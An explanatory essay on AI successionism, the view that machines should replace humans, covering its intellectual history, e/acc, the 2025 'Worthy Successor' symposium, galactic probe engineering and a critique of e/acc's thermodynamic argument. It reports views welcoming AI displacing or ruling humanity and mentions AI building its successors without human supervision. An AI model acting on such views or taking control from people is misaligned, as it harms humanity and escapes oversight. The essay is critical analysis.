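# Should machines inherit the galaxy? The arguments for building superintelligence and for fearing it

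## The idea of machine successors and the people who hold it

AI successionism is the view that artificial minds should replace humans as the main shapers of the future, even if humans die out. Its adherents expect such minds to understand nature better than people can and to spread beyond Earth, eventually through the galaxy. Many conclude that building these minds soon would be good. Some opponents find the prospect repellent. Others share much of the ambition and hope for a vast future in space, but fear that rushing carelessly would prevent it.

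The successor that both sides usually have in mind is a superintelligence, an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term has recently taken on a much looser meaning in the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’*, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and California's governor responded by ordering his own agencies to keep the old term. The federal usage would presumably cover even an ordinary spam filter.

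Transhumanism is older and milder than successionism. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for instance by living far longer or thinking faster. Taken far enough, this leads to posthumans, beings whose capacities lie far outside the human range. A posthuman might descend from a human, for instance through mind uploading (copying the working structure of a brain into software), or engineers might build one from scratch. Much of the pressure to go beyond enhancing humans and create something no longer human comes from plans for space. As The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out, a body that needs oxygen, water and food cannot reach other galaxies, and even Mars is difficult. Anyone who promises that "we" will live among the stars therefore has to explain whether "we" means humans or posthumans.

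Accelerationism is a family of views that technological and market change should be sped up rather than restrained. Its adherents agree on little else. Left-wing accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to use automation to move beyond capitalism, while the British philosopher Nick Land thought capitalism would supersede humanity. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and argues for unrestricted AI progress, partly on the basis of thermodynamics. A separate, violent far-right movement is also called accelerationism, and its members promote racial attacks in the hope of collapsing society and founding a white ethnostate. Land's later politics are also far-right and hostile to democracy and equality, but his accelerationism is a theory about capital and machines, not a plan for terrorism.

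### From Fedorov to e/acc

The Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to conquer death, resurrect its ancestors by scientific means and settle other worlds to house them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had studied in Fedorov's library as a young man, developed the rocket theory for space travel and expected life in space to change the human form. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined scientists who exchange their bodies for mechanical housings, link their brains and leave Earth, while unmodified humans stay behind in something like a human zoo. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist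 at Carnegie Mellon University, described robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the world.

At the University of Warwick in the 1990s, Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit described a capitalism that keeps revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpasses and eliminates humanity. Ray Kurzweil brought a friendlier version to a mass readership, above all in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which people merge with their machines and intelligence fills the universe. Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, would fight a war that killed billions. Four pseudonymous authors launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a newsletter in May 2022, and Forbes later identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as the physicist Guillaume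 Verdon. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which brought the case for accelerating technology to readers who had never heard of Land.

These writers disagree about who the successors are. Bernal and Kurzweil mean altered people, Good and Land mean machines that people make, and Moravec allows for both.

### Whether to go there, and how fast

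Public argument tends to conflate whether a posthuman future is desirable with whether to develop AI quickly, but answering one question doesn't settle the other. Andreessen wants speed, yet in his manifesto he describes a future with fifty billion or more humans, some of them on other planets. Someone who longs for a posthuman civilisation may want to approach it slowly because so much would depend on getting it right.

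| Position | Is a posthuman future desirable? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Successionists | Yes, with or without biological humans | Often as fast as possible, but not by necessity |
| Transhumanists who want humans to merge with machines or live beside them | Yes, provided that humans can join in or at least carry on | Usually fast |
| Cautious transhumanists | Yes, on the same terms | Later, once people know how to do it safely |
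| Opponents of a posthuman future | No | Anything from a ban to rapid progress on AI that stays a tool |

People in the first row differ on how fast to proceed. Verdon wants advanced AI as soon as possible, and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" (quoted by the journalist Sigal Samuel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a condition. He sees the moral aim of advanced AI as creating a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next, according to a June 2025 WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. That standard gives a successionist reason to be patient, since nobody yet knows how to check whether a system meets it.

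Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest example of why the questions should be kept apart. He has argued for years that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he wants its development stopped. Yet the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a fierce critic of nearly everyone in this debate, writes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that Yudkowsky's ideal is a world of digital beings living in huge simulations, powered by swarms of solar collectors around stars. If Torres reports him correctly, Yudkowsky and the merger enthusiasts want much the same future but recommend opposite policies.

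People who reject a posthuman future altogether still disagree about technology. Pope Leo, in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, asks humanity to "remain profoundly human." Samuel interprets such responses as accepting technology that cures disease but refusing technology that augments the species. She finds that inadequate because humans have always changed, and even the farming diet reshaped their jaws. Her objection does not apply to someone who only wants people to remain in charge of whatever changes come next.

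Successionism is distinct from the view that AIs should govern for the benefit of humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* separates "true successionism", in which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which humans put aligned AIs (systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend) in positions of control because people would live better under them. The argument for handoverism is that a state is a service provider, so if machines can legislate better than politicians, there is no more reason to refuse them than to refuse robot rubbish collectors. A successionist does not need to claim that AI government would benefit humans.

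The other attitude is resignation. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, describes a mostly unspoken expectation in the technology industry that human primacy will end. He does not call it a positive vision. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an engineer at a large AI laboratory who said that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Such people may build the same systems as a convinced successionist, but they do not think the result is good, and evidence that changed their forecast could change their minds.

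### How visible the movement has become

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the idea of a "Worthy Successor". Samuel attended on condition that she name nobody except the keynote speakers, and Vox published her account the following May. Attendees included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that might not be its best carrier, and the talk drew loud applause.

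Over drinks afterwards, attendees expressed different views. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, with the AI working out how and then directing its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would in some sense live on in systems trained on human text. Others preferred to call themselves transhumanists. Faggella had held an earlier gathering under the same title in a San Francisco mansion, and had told WIRED's reporter that it was about "posthuman transition", not AI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

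A month after the New York meeting, David A. Price published an essay in the Wall Street Journal about people he called the "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts from it. Price begins with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who argued passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Price dates the conversation in which Page made this argument to 2017, when the physicist Max Tegmark recounted it in *Life 3.0*, while Samuel dates Page's dispute with Elon Musk over the same idea to 2015. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told Price in an interview that human DNA is not sacred. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told him that AI researchers at dinners and parties routinely describe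 attachment to the human species as a kind of mind virus.

*Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's retelling of Price's essay for Futurism, describes a secret hope where Price reports public statements of tolerance. Sutton, as Price quotes him, says that humanity's passing would be acceptable if humanity were holding the universe back. Accounts also differ on how many people hold such views. Samuel writes that this is "not a fringe view", Price calls it a niche position with influential believers, and Lanier says that the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Price and Lanier are probably closer to the truth, because a symposium attracts people who like its theme, and even then some attendees, including Carson, came to disagree. Interviews and overheard talk can establish that well-placed people hold the view, but not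 how many do. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) describes successionism as a growing movement. It counts Musk as a supporter based on a post in which he likened humanity to a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses cultural evolution to explain why the view might appeal to people who build AI. Working on a technology that may be disastrous is uncomfortable, it argues, and ideas that relieve the discomfort spread. The most welcome story makes the builder a hero, puts history on his side and ends well. Successionism fits that story, but as the essay acknowledges, so do "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" and the belief that the risk is small. The explanation therefore applies to cautious laboratories as well as reckless ones,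 and it leaves open whether any of these beliefs is true.

### Built minds and transformed humans

Torres objects to the word "successionism", arguing that journalists who use it, including Samuel, give the impression that only one eccentric group in Silicon Valley favours a future without biological humans. Torres describes two routes to that future. In one, engineers create autonomous superintelligences from nothing that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". In the other, some people become posthuman through enhancement or uploading, and biological humans die out. Torres considers belief in this second route mainstream within what they call the TESCREAL movement. TESCREAL is an acronym for a cluster of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Many who believe in the second route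 strongly oppose successionism.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and he signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to digitise its customers' brains. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI-driven medicine might allow radical changes to human biology and that uploading might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Neither man says that ordinary humans should disappear. Torres says that people who accept posthumans but hope ordinary humans persist hold the "coexistence view", while those who welcome the disappearance of ordinary humans hold the "replacement view". But Torres argues that coexistence would not last, because posthumans running the world would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless in science, the economy and politics while still consuming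 resources that posthumans could put to other uses.

That argument depends on its last step, which assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. But people already spend a good deal on wild animals and on relatives who will never repay them. Whether posthumans would do the same depends on their values, which nobody can infer from their intelligence. Still, Torres has found a real gap, because a hope of coexistence doesn't protect the weaker party unless someone can say what would enforce it. The label "pro-extinctionist" is harder to defend when applied to someone like Amodei, who, as Torres concedes, would probably never say in public that the species should die out. It describes what Torres predicts will follow from people's plans, whereas "successionist" describes what they want. Whichever label is used, the distinction between built and transformed successors matters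 for any argument that rests on continuity, because an uploaded person may remember a human childhood and a machine built from nothing will not.

### The state of AI in late 2026

These questions seemed remote for as long as superintelligence did. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written "Superintelligence is arriving" and had urged society not to accept a "handover" to AI. Musk declared that it had already arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) records the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that there is still no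 car that can drive itself in all conditions, something most seventeen-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours. LeCun's point holds against Musk, because even a correct proof would show extraordinary ability in one field, not in nearly all of them. It is less reassuring about the next few years. Teslo found many people in San Francisco talking of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors to themselves, as perhaps only months away. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes at length a statement in which Amodei says that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "without meaningful human supervision or understanding", and that limits on the process may be needed.

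## How a machine civilisation could spread through the galaxy

Nearly every detailed plan for settling the galaxy sends machines instead of people, mainly because of time, radiation and weight. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light years away. A ship moving at a tenth of light speed, well over a thousand times faster than any probe now leaving the solar system, would take more than forty years to get there and a million years to cross the Milky Way. A crew would travel without the protection of Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field, and the ship's speed would add to the radiation. At a tenth of light speed, a hydrogen nucleus in the ship's path would hit the hull with about as much energy as a particle from decaying uranium, and at 99 per cent of light speed, with over a thousand times more.

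Every extra kilogram on a starship takes energy to launch and far more fuel to stop. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that a ship carrying human couples, life support and an onboard factory would weigh thousands of tons. Data weigh almost nothing by comparison. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would fill 100 terabytes, so a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could store such records for everyone in Britain. Nobody knows whether these records would be enough to run human minds, but an artificial mind would avoid this problem because it is already data.

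*Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* develops the idea that minds could travel as signals at light speed once machines had built receivers at the other end. *More Recent Developments*, a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that Max Tegmark has discussed such probes as a way for people to settle other planets. Machines would have to go first, but that doesn't determine whether they or humans would inherit the places they reach.

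### The standard design

The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how an automaton could build copies of itself. The probe would land, mine local material and build more probes, which would fly on to other stars. Replication isn't worth the effort for a survey of a few nearby stars, but *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) found that it is the better strategy once the search covers more than 1,000 stars and reaches beyond 100 light years.

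The first detailed version of a self-reproducing probe grew out of Project Daedalus, a British study of the 1970s. According to *Xenology*, the uncrewed Daedalus ship would have flown past Barnard's Star, six light years away, without braking. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketched a descendant that could reproduce about once every thousand years, given a roughly tenfold improvement in space and manufacturing technology. Half of this probe's payload was a "seed" factory, according to Centauri Dreams. A 1980 NASA summer study included a self-replicating factory for the Moon, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

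Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how a civilisation could spread much further, to every galaxy within reach. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to look for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Their argument depends mainly on two assumptions: that people can eventually reproduce anything that occurs in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that people can automate any task they can perform.

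The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building one from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, use the power to mine material and launch it into orbit, and turn it into mirrors that send back power for more mining. The calculation assumes that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, a tenth of this goes into lifting material, each batch takes five years to process and place, and half the planet is usable. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in about 31 years and, because growth is exponential, remove most of it in the last four.

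Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, accelerate the probes so that they don't have to carry fuel to get up to speed. Dust is the main danger during the cruise. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that folds into a cross-section of one square centimetre and survives any impact weaker than a grenade blast. They would send 40 probes to each galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed so that one arrives, and two probes at lower speeds.

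Braking is harder, because here the probe must carry its fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed as

Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)],

where c is the speed of light, u the effective exhaust speed, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass left afterwards. The starting mass therefore grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. After braking, a replicator of 30 grams lands on an asteroid, spreads small solar collectors, extracts materials and builds larger machines, until it can make a new Dyson swarm and launch probes at the stars around it. Because each swarm launches at all its targets at once, two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

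| Braking rocket | Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Swarm output needed, 30-gram replicator | Swarm output needed, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

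The paper's title comes from the fusion row. The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator. The last column instead uses the mass of Freitas's replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper bound.

Solar panels, fission reactors and electromagnetic launchers all exist, though nobody has run any of them at close to this scale or speed. Nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts, including computer chips, from raw rock. *Self replicating probes in SETI* optimistically describes the technology as "under development and imminent", and cites a way to print neural-network circuits from asteroid-like materials. But a way to make one component is far short of a factory that reproduces itself unattended. The 30-gram replicator is even more speculative. Armstrong and Sandberg support the idea by pointing to the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree, but an acorn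 relies on soil, air and water that other living things have prepared.

Their calculation is more sensitive to dust than to rocket efficiency. They assume fission rockets at 90 per cent of the theoretical efficiency, though they put current reactor designs at somewhat over 50. At 50 per cent, by the same equation, the launch mass rises about a hundredfold, to some 3,400 tons. The swarm would then need two days instead of half an hour, which hardly matters. But they concede that if large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond our own small group of galaxies would become problematic. In their formula, the number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of these grains. At the highest speed and greatest distance, the tenfold increase would raise it from about 30 per galaxy to nearly a thousand trillion.

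### Crossing the Milky Way

A slower scheme, without planet-sized projects or extreme speeds, is enough to spread through a single galaxy. Suppose that probes cross 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years, fly at a tenth of light speed, and spend 500 years mining and building at each stop. Each of the 10,000 hops then takes 600 years, including 100 years of flight, so the crossing takes 6 million years.

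| Speed (share of light speed) | 50 years per stop | 500 years per stop | 5,000 years per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 million years | 15 million years | 60 million years |
| 10% | 1.5 million years | 6 million years | 51 million years |
| 50% | 0.7 million years | 5.2 million years | 50.2 million years |

Beyond a tenth of light speed, faster ships barely shorten the spread across the galaxy unless the factories also get faster. Lengthening each hop to 100 light years cuts the 6 million years to 1.5 million. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites the physicist Frank Tipler's range of 4 million to 300 million years, which depends on speed in the same way. All these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of roughly ten billion years. However, the scheme assumes that machines work unattended for a century or more in flight and then build a complete industry, ten thousand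 times in a row.

### How much of the universe is in reach

The expansion of space limits how far a machine civilisation could spread. Because the expansion is accelerating, even light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can currently observe.

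The number of galaxies a civilisation could reach is shrinking by about three a year, or one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would therefore put about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach, 100 million years about 2 per cent and a billion years about 20 per cent. During the 6 million years of the worked example, roughly 0.1 per cent would become unreachable. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would remain within reach.

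Speed matters far more than an early start. A civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed could travel a tenth as far as light and reach a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower than Ord's partly because they count only bright galaxies, and partly because they assume that probes coast and lose speed as space expands. Ord's figures for travel below light speed assume that ships maintain their speed.

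All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough, the limit on reachable galaxies would vanish. If it strengthened, the expansion of space might eventually tear apart even atoms, and a patient civilisation would have much less time than it expected.

### Power and computation

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight (about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for Earth). A Type II civilisation uses as much as its star puts out (4 × 10²⁶ watts), which a complete Dyson swarm would capture. A Type III civilisation uses as much as all the stars in its galaxy put out (4 × 10³⁷ watts). Ord adds a fourth level, the reachable universe, at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. He estimates that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a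 ten-thousandth of the Type I level.

Power would matter to a society of artificial minds mostly for the thinking it makes possible. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a swarm that caught all the Sun's light could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

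The minimum energy needed to erase information falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as many erasures as today. A civilisation that wanted the most computation would therefore gather matter early, store it and wait. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such low temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the advantage of waiting. The principle also applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discarded information could in theory avoid most of this energy use.

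### The silence of the sky

If a few million years are enough to fill a galaxy, somebody should have filled ours already. Tipler argued in 1980 that the absence of alien probes shows that the galaxy has no other technological civilisations. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a probe copying itself exponentially could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years. That risk gives a prudent builder a reason not to launch one, but Tipler's argument requires only that one builder launch a probe anyway.

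Armstrong and Sandberg's design makes the absence of alien visitors harder to explain, because they could also have come from other galaxies. Civilisations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. One explanation is that something regularly destroys civilisations before they expand, which would be a bad sign for our own chances of spreading through the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg find this hard to believe, because the disaster would have to strike every civilisation after it developed dangerous technology but before its first launches, a period that might last only decades.

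Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explain how expansion could be common even though the sky looks empty. If evolution has to pass n very unlikely steps to produce advanced life, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ, and Earth's history suggests an n of around 6. Most advanced life should then appear much later than we did, on planets of small stars that burn for trillions of years. They explain our early appearance by arguing that "grabby" civilisations will soon have taken all the room. These civilisations expand fast, visibly alter the regions they hold and let no new rivals arise there, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before they filled the space.

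Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilisations has three parameters. They estimate n, the number of hard steps in evolution, from Earth's history, and the rate at which civilisations appear by assuming that our own date is typical. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no such civilisations. We would see slow expanders as huge altered patches of sky, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so they already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen. This implies that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Grabby civilisations would now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

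This model assumes an empty sky, so the empty sky cannot also be evidence for it. Its support comes from how early we seem to have appeared, but that is only roughly a one-in-ten coincidence if planets stay habitable for no more than about ten billion years. If the model is right, neighbours would limit a civilisation's spread long before cosmic expansion did. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, well under one per cent of Ord's 20 billion.

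Other writers suspect that expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silence is evidence against civilisations that harness whole galaxies but not against machines that spread unobtrusively, and recommends looking for weak signals and nearby artefacts. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous species get killed, or that species keep quiet for fear of it. Armstrong and Sandberg judge that colonising the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. But for hiding to explain the silence, every faction in every civilisation would have to choose it, unless one early civilisation policed the rest.

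### Distance, drift and copying errors

A message from one side of the Milky Way to the other takes 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as people have been writing. No central government could learn of a distant rebellion in time to respond. Hanson and colleagues therefore expect expansion without large-scale coordination. Ord warns that over such periods a civilisation's values might drift so far that we would be tempted to say another civilisation had replaced it. Competition that rewards the fastest colonisers could add to the drift. Successionists therefore face the possibility that the minds that finally hold the galaxy will have as little in common with the machines people built as those machines have with people.

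Armstrong and Sandberg reply that drift depends on the number of generations. In the worked example, the farthest colony descends from the first probe through 10,000 rounds of copying. Launching probes directly at every target cuts that to two or three, which gives them less opportunity to evolve and makes it easier for the founders to fix the colonies' aims in advance. Someone who cares what kind of mind inherits the galaxy therefore has a reason to wait for the more demanding technology that direct launches require.

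Copying hardware and software raises a similar problem, because mistakes can build up over successive copies until the line fails. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) proposes this "error catastrophe" as the reason we have not found any probes. It adds that a civilisation that lasts a few millennia would have little use for probes that reproduce indefinitely, though this argument is weaker for a machine society that expects to last much longer. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues more generally that probes may face the same limits on survival as living species.

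Engineers have defences against copying errors that organisms lack. A probe can compare its blueprint with several stored copies before it builds anything, and Tipler pointed out that its makers can send new instructions by radio. Fatal errors need not stop the spread either. If one copy in a hundred fails, a chain of 10,000 copies in which each probe builds only one successor will almost certainly break, but if each probe builds several, only the defective ones are lost. Errors that change what a probe does but leave it able to reproduce are more dangerous. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* repeats a warning by the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba that replicators might evolve to prey on one another. A probe that had lost its error-checking would also pass that defect to all its descendants.

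## The argument from thermodynamics

Known physics may allow machines to fill the galaxy. The founders of effective accelerationism argue that physics also favours this outcome, and that people should therefore help it along. Guillaume Verdon and a co-founder known as Bayeslord set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

The argument relies on two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy measures how far energy and matter have spread out. When petrol burns and its heat drifts off into the air, free energy falls and entropy rises. The *Notes* are brief and loosely ordered, but their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

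1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Futures in which it does so are exponentially more probable.
2. Life arose in this way. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency, because a larger number of replicators uses up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence is a further refinement that helps living things find resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
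4. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
5. The tendency therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up, mainly by leaving markets and new technologies free to develop.
7. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and intelligence has to move into non-biological forms to reach it. Nobody owes biology any particular loyalty.

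The first five steps describe the world, and the last two recommend a course of action. A key word also changes. In the first step, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the sixth, civilisations convert free energy into "utility". The *Notes* never explain how entropy, which is mostly waste heat, becomes utility, which is whatever someone finds worth having.

### What Jeremy England showed

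The *Notes* credit the first step to the physicist Jeremy England, who was at MIT when he published *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013). England wanted to know how much heat something must give off when it copies itself. His answer was a lower bound:

βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ)

- Δq is the average heat released into the surroundings during one replication.
- β is 1/(k_B T), where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying the heat by β gives the entropy that the surroundings gain.
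- Δs_int is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the replicator and its raw materials. Like the other terms, it is in units of k_B.
- g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
- δ is the rate at which each replicator turns back into the exact ingredients that went into it.

The left side is the total entropy that one act of copying produces. The bound holds because molecular processes can run in both directions. If a process releases heat Q, it is e^(βQ) times as likely to run forwards as backwards, so releasing 10 k_B T makes the forward direction about 22,000 times as likely. England applied this rule to the change from one replicator to two. If replicators copy themselves a thousand times as fast as they revert to ingredients, each act of copying must produce at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units of entropy. Raising the ratio to a million only doubles the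 minimum. As *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out, the minimum falls to zero when the two rates are equal and the population is not growing.

The result therefore implies that the minimum heat a replicator must release rises with how fast it copies itself and how long it lasts. England's 2012 draft of the paper illustrates this with RNA and the more durable DNA. An RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that copies it supplies about 10. A DNA molecule that copied itself equally fast by the same reaction would have to release at least 16, which is more than the reaction can supply. The bound does not predict whether replicators will appear or set a target for how much heat they should release.

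Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the inequality doesn't limit real replicators even in this modest way. Thermodynamics fixes the ratio between the speeds of making and unmaking a replicator, and that ratio is the same for every route between ingredients and replicator. If replicators mostly turn back into ingredients by falling apart on their own, they must also mostly form on their own, and so are not really replicating.

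Real replicators avoid this contradiction because they usually break down into waste products, which makes copying and decay separate processes whose rates no general law links. England substituted the rate of breakdown into waste for the rate of turning back into ingredients, assuming that the second is slower. Kolchinsky replies that turning back into ingredients can be far faster in RNA under some conditions, and that the substitute is almost useless for bacteria. With the death rate of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the bound requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England estimates that a division produces about 330 billion. Kolchinsky accepts the general law behind the inequality and objects only to its use for growth and decay rates.

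England himself made limited claims for the result. He told MIT News that it offered "a little bit more of a handle" on the selection forces that may have acted on early RNA and DNA. In his draft, he stressed that self-replication exists only relative to an observer, who decides which arrangements of atoms count as copies. That fits poorly with the idea that the universe favours replication. He has also objected to a similar leap from his physics to a worldview, protesting in the Wall Street Journal after Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin* featured a physicist called Jeremy England whose work seemed to make God unnecessary.

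### From a minimum to a tendency

England's bound gives e/acc only a minimum for the heat released when something copies itself, which doesn't show that living things tend to release as much heat as possible. Similarly, a car needs a minimum amount of fuel to get from London to Edinburgh, but that doesn't mean cars tend to burn as much fuel as possible. In his draft, England even praises *E. coli* for copying itself so efficiently, with less than three times the heat he thought physics required.

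In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Guillaume Verdon* (2023), Verdon made the stronger claim that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely". But the exponential in the physics compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. A reaction that releases a lot of heat is very unlikely to undo itself, but it may still be less likely to happen than one that releases little. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a clean flask at room temperature for years, whereas a spark makes it burn at once. The reaction releases the same large amount of heat either way, so the amount of heat cannot be what determines its speed.

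England's later work on "dissipative adaptation", the phrase the *Notes* use, comes closer to supporting Verdon's argument. Matter driven repeatedly from outside, for example by light or vibration, sometimes settles into arrangements that it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy, because those changes are hard to undo. The outcome also depends on how stable each arrangement is and how easily the matter can reach it. The work therefore supports the claim that some driven systems drift towards greater dissipation under some conditions, but not a law that covers bacteria, stock markets and galactic empires.

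Even if nature favoured dissipation, it would not necessarily favour life. Verdon told Fridman that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass, but seventy kilograms of dry wood burning in an hour gives off heat about three thousand times as fast as a resting person of the same weight. Similarly, a swarm of blank black panels around the Sun would turn sunlight into waste heat just as effectively as a same-sized swarm of thinking machines.

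Verdon could reply that a bonfire goes out, whereas life looks for more fuel. This is a fair point, and over long periods intelligence may well release energy that nothing else would. Much of the world's coal, for example, lay underground for some three hundred million years until people dug it up and burned it. But in all that time no thermodynamic pressure brought miners into existence. Miners exist because of biological evolution and human history, and neither follows from the second law of thermodynamics, the principle that total entropy does not decrease.

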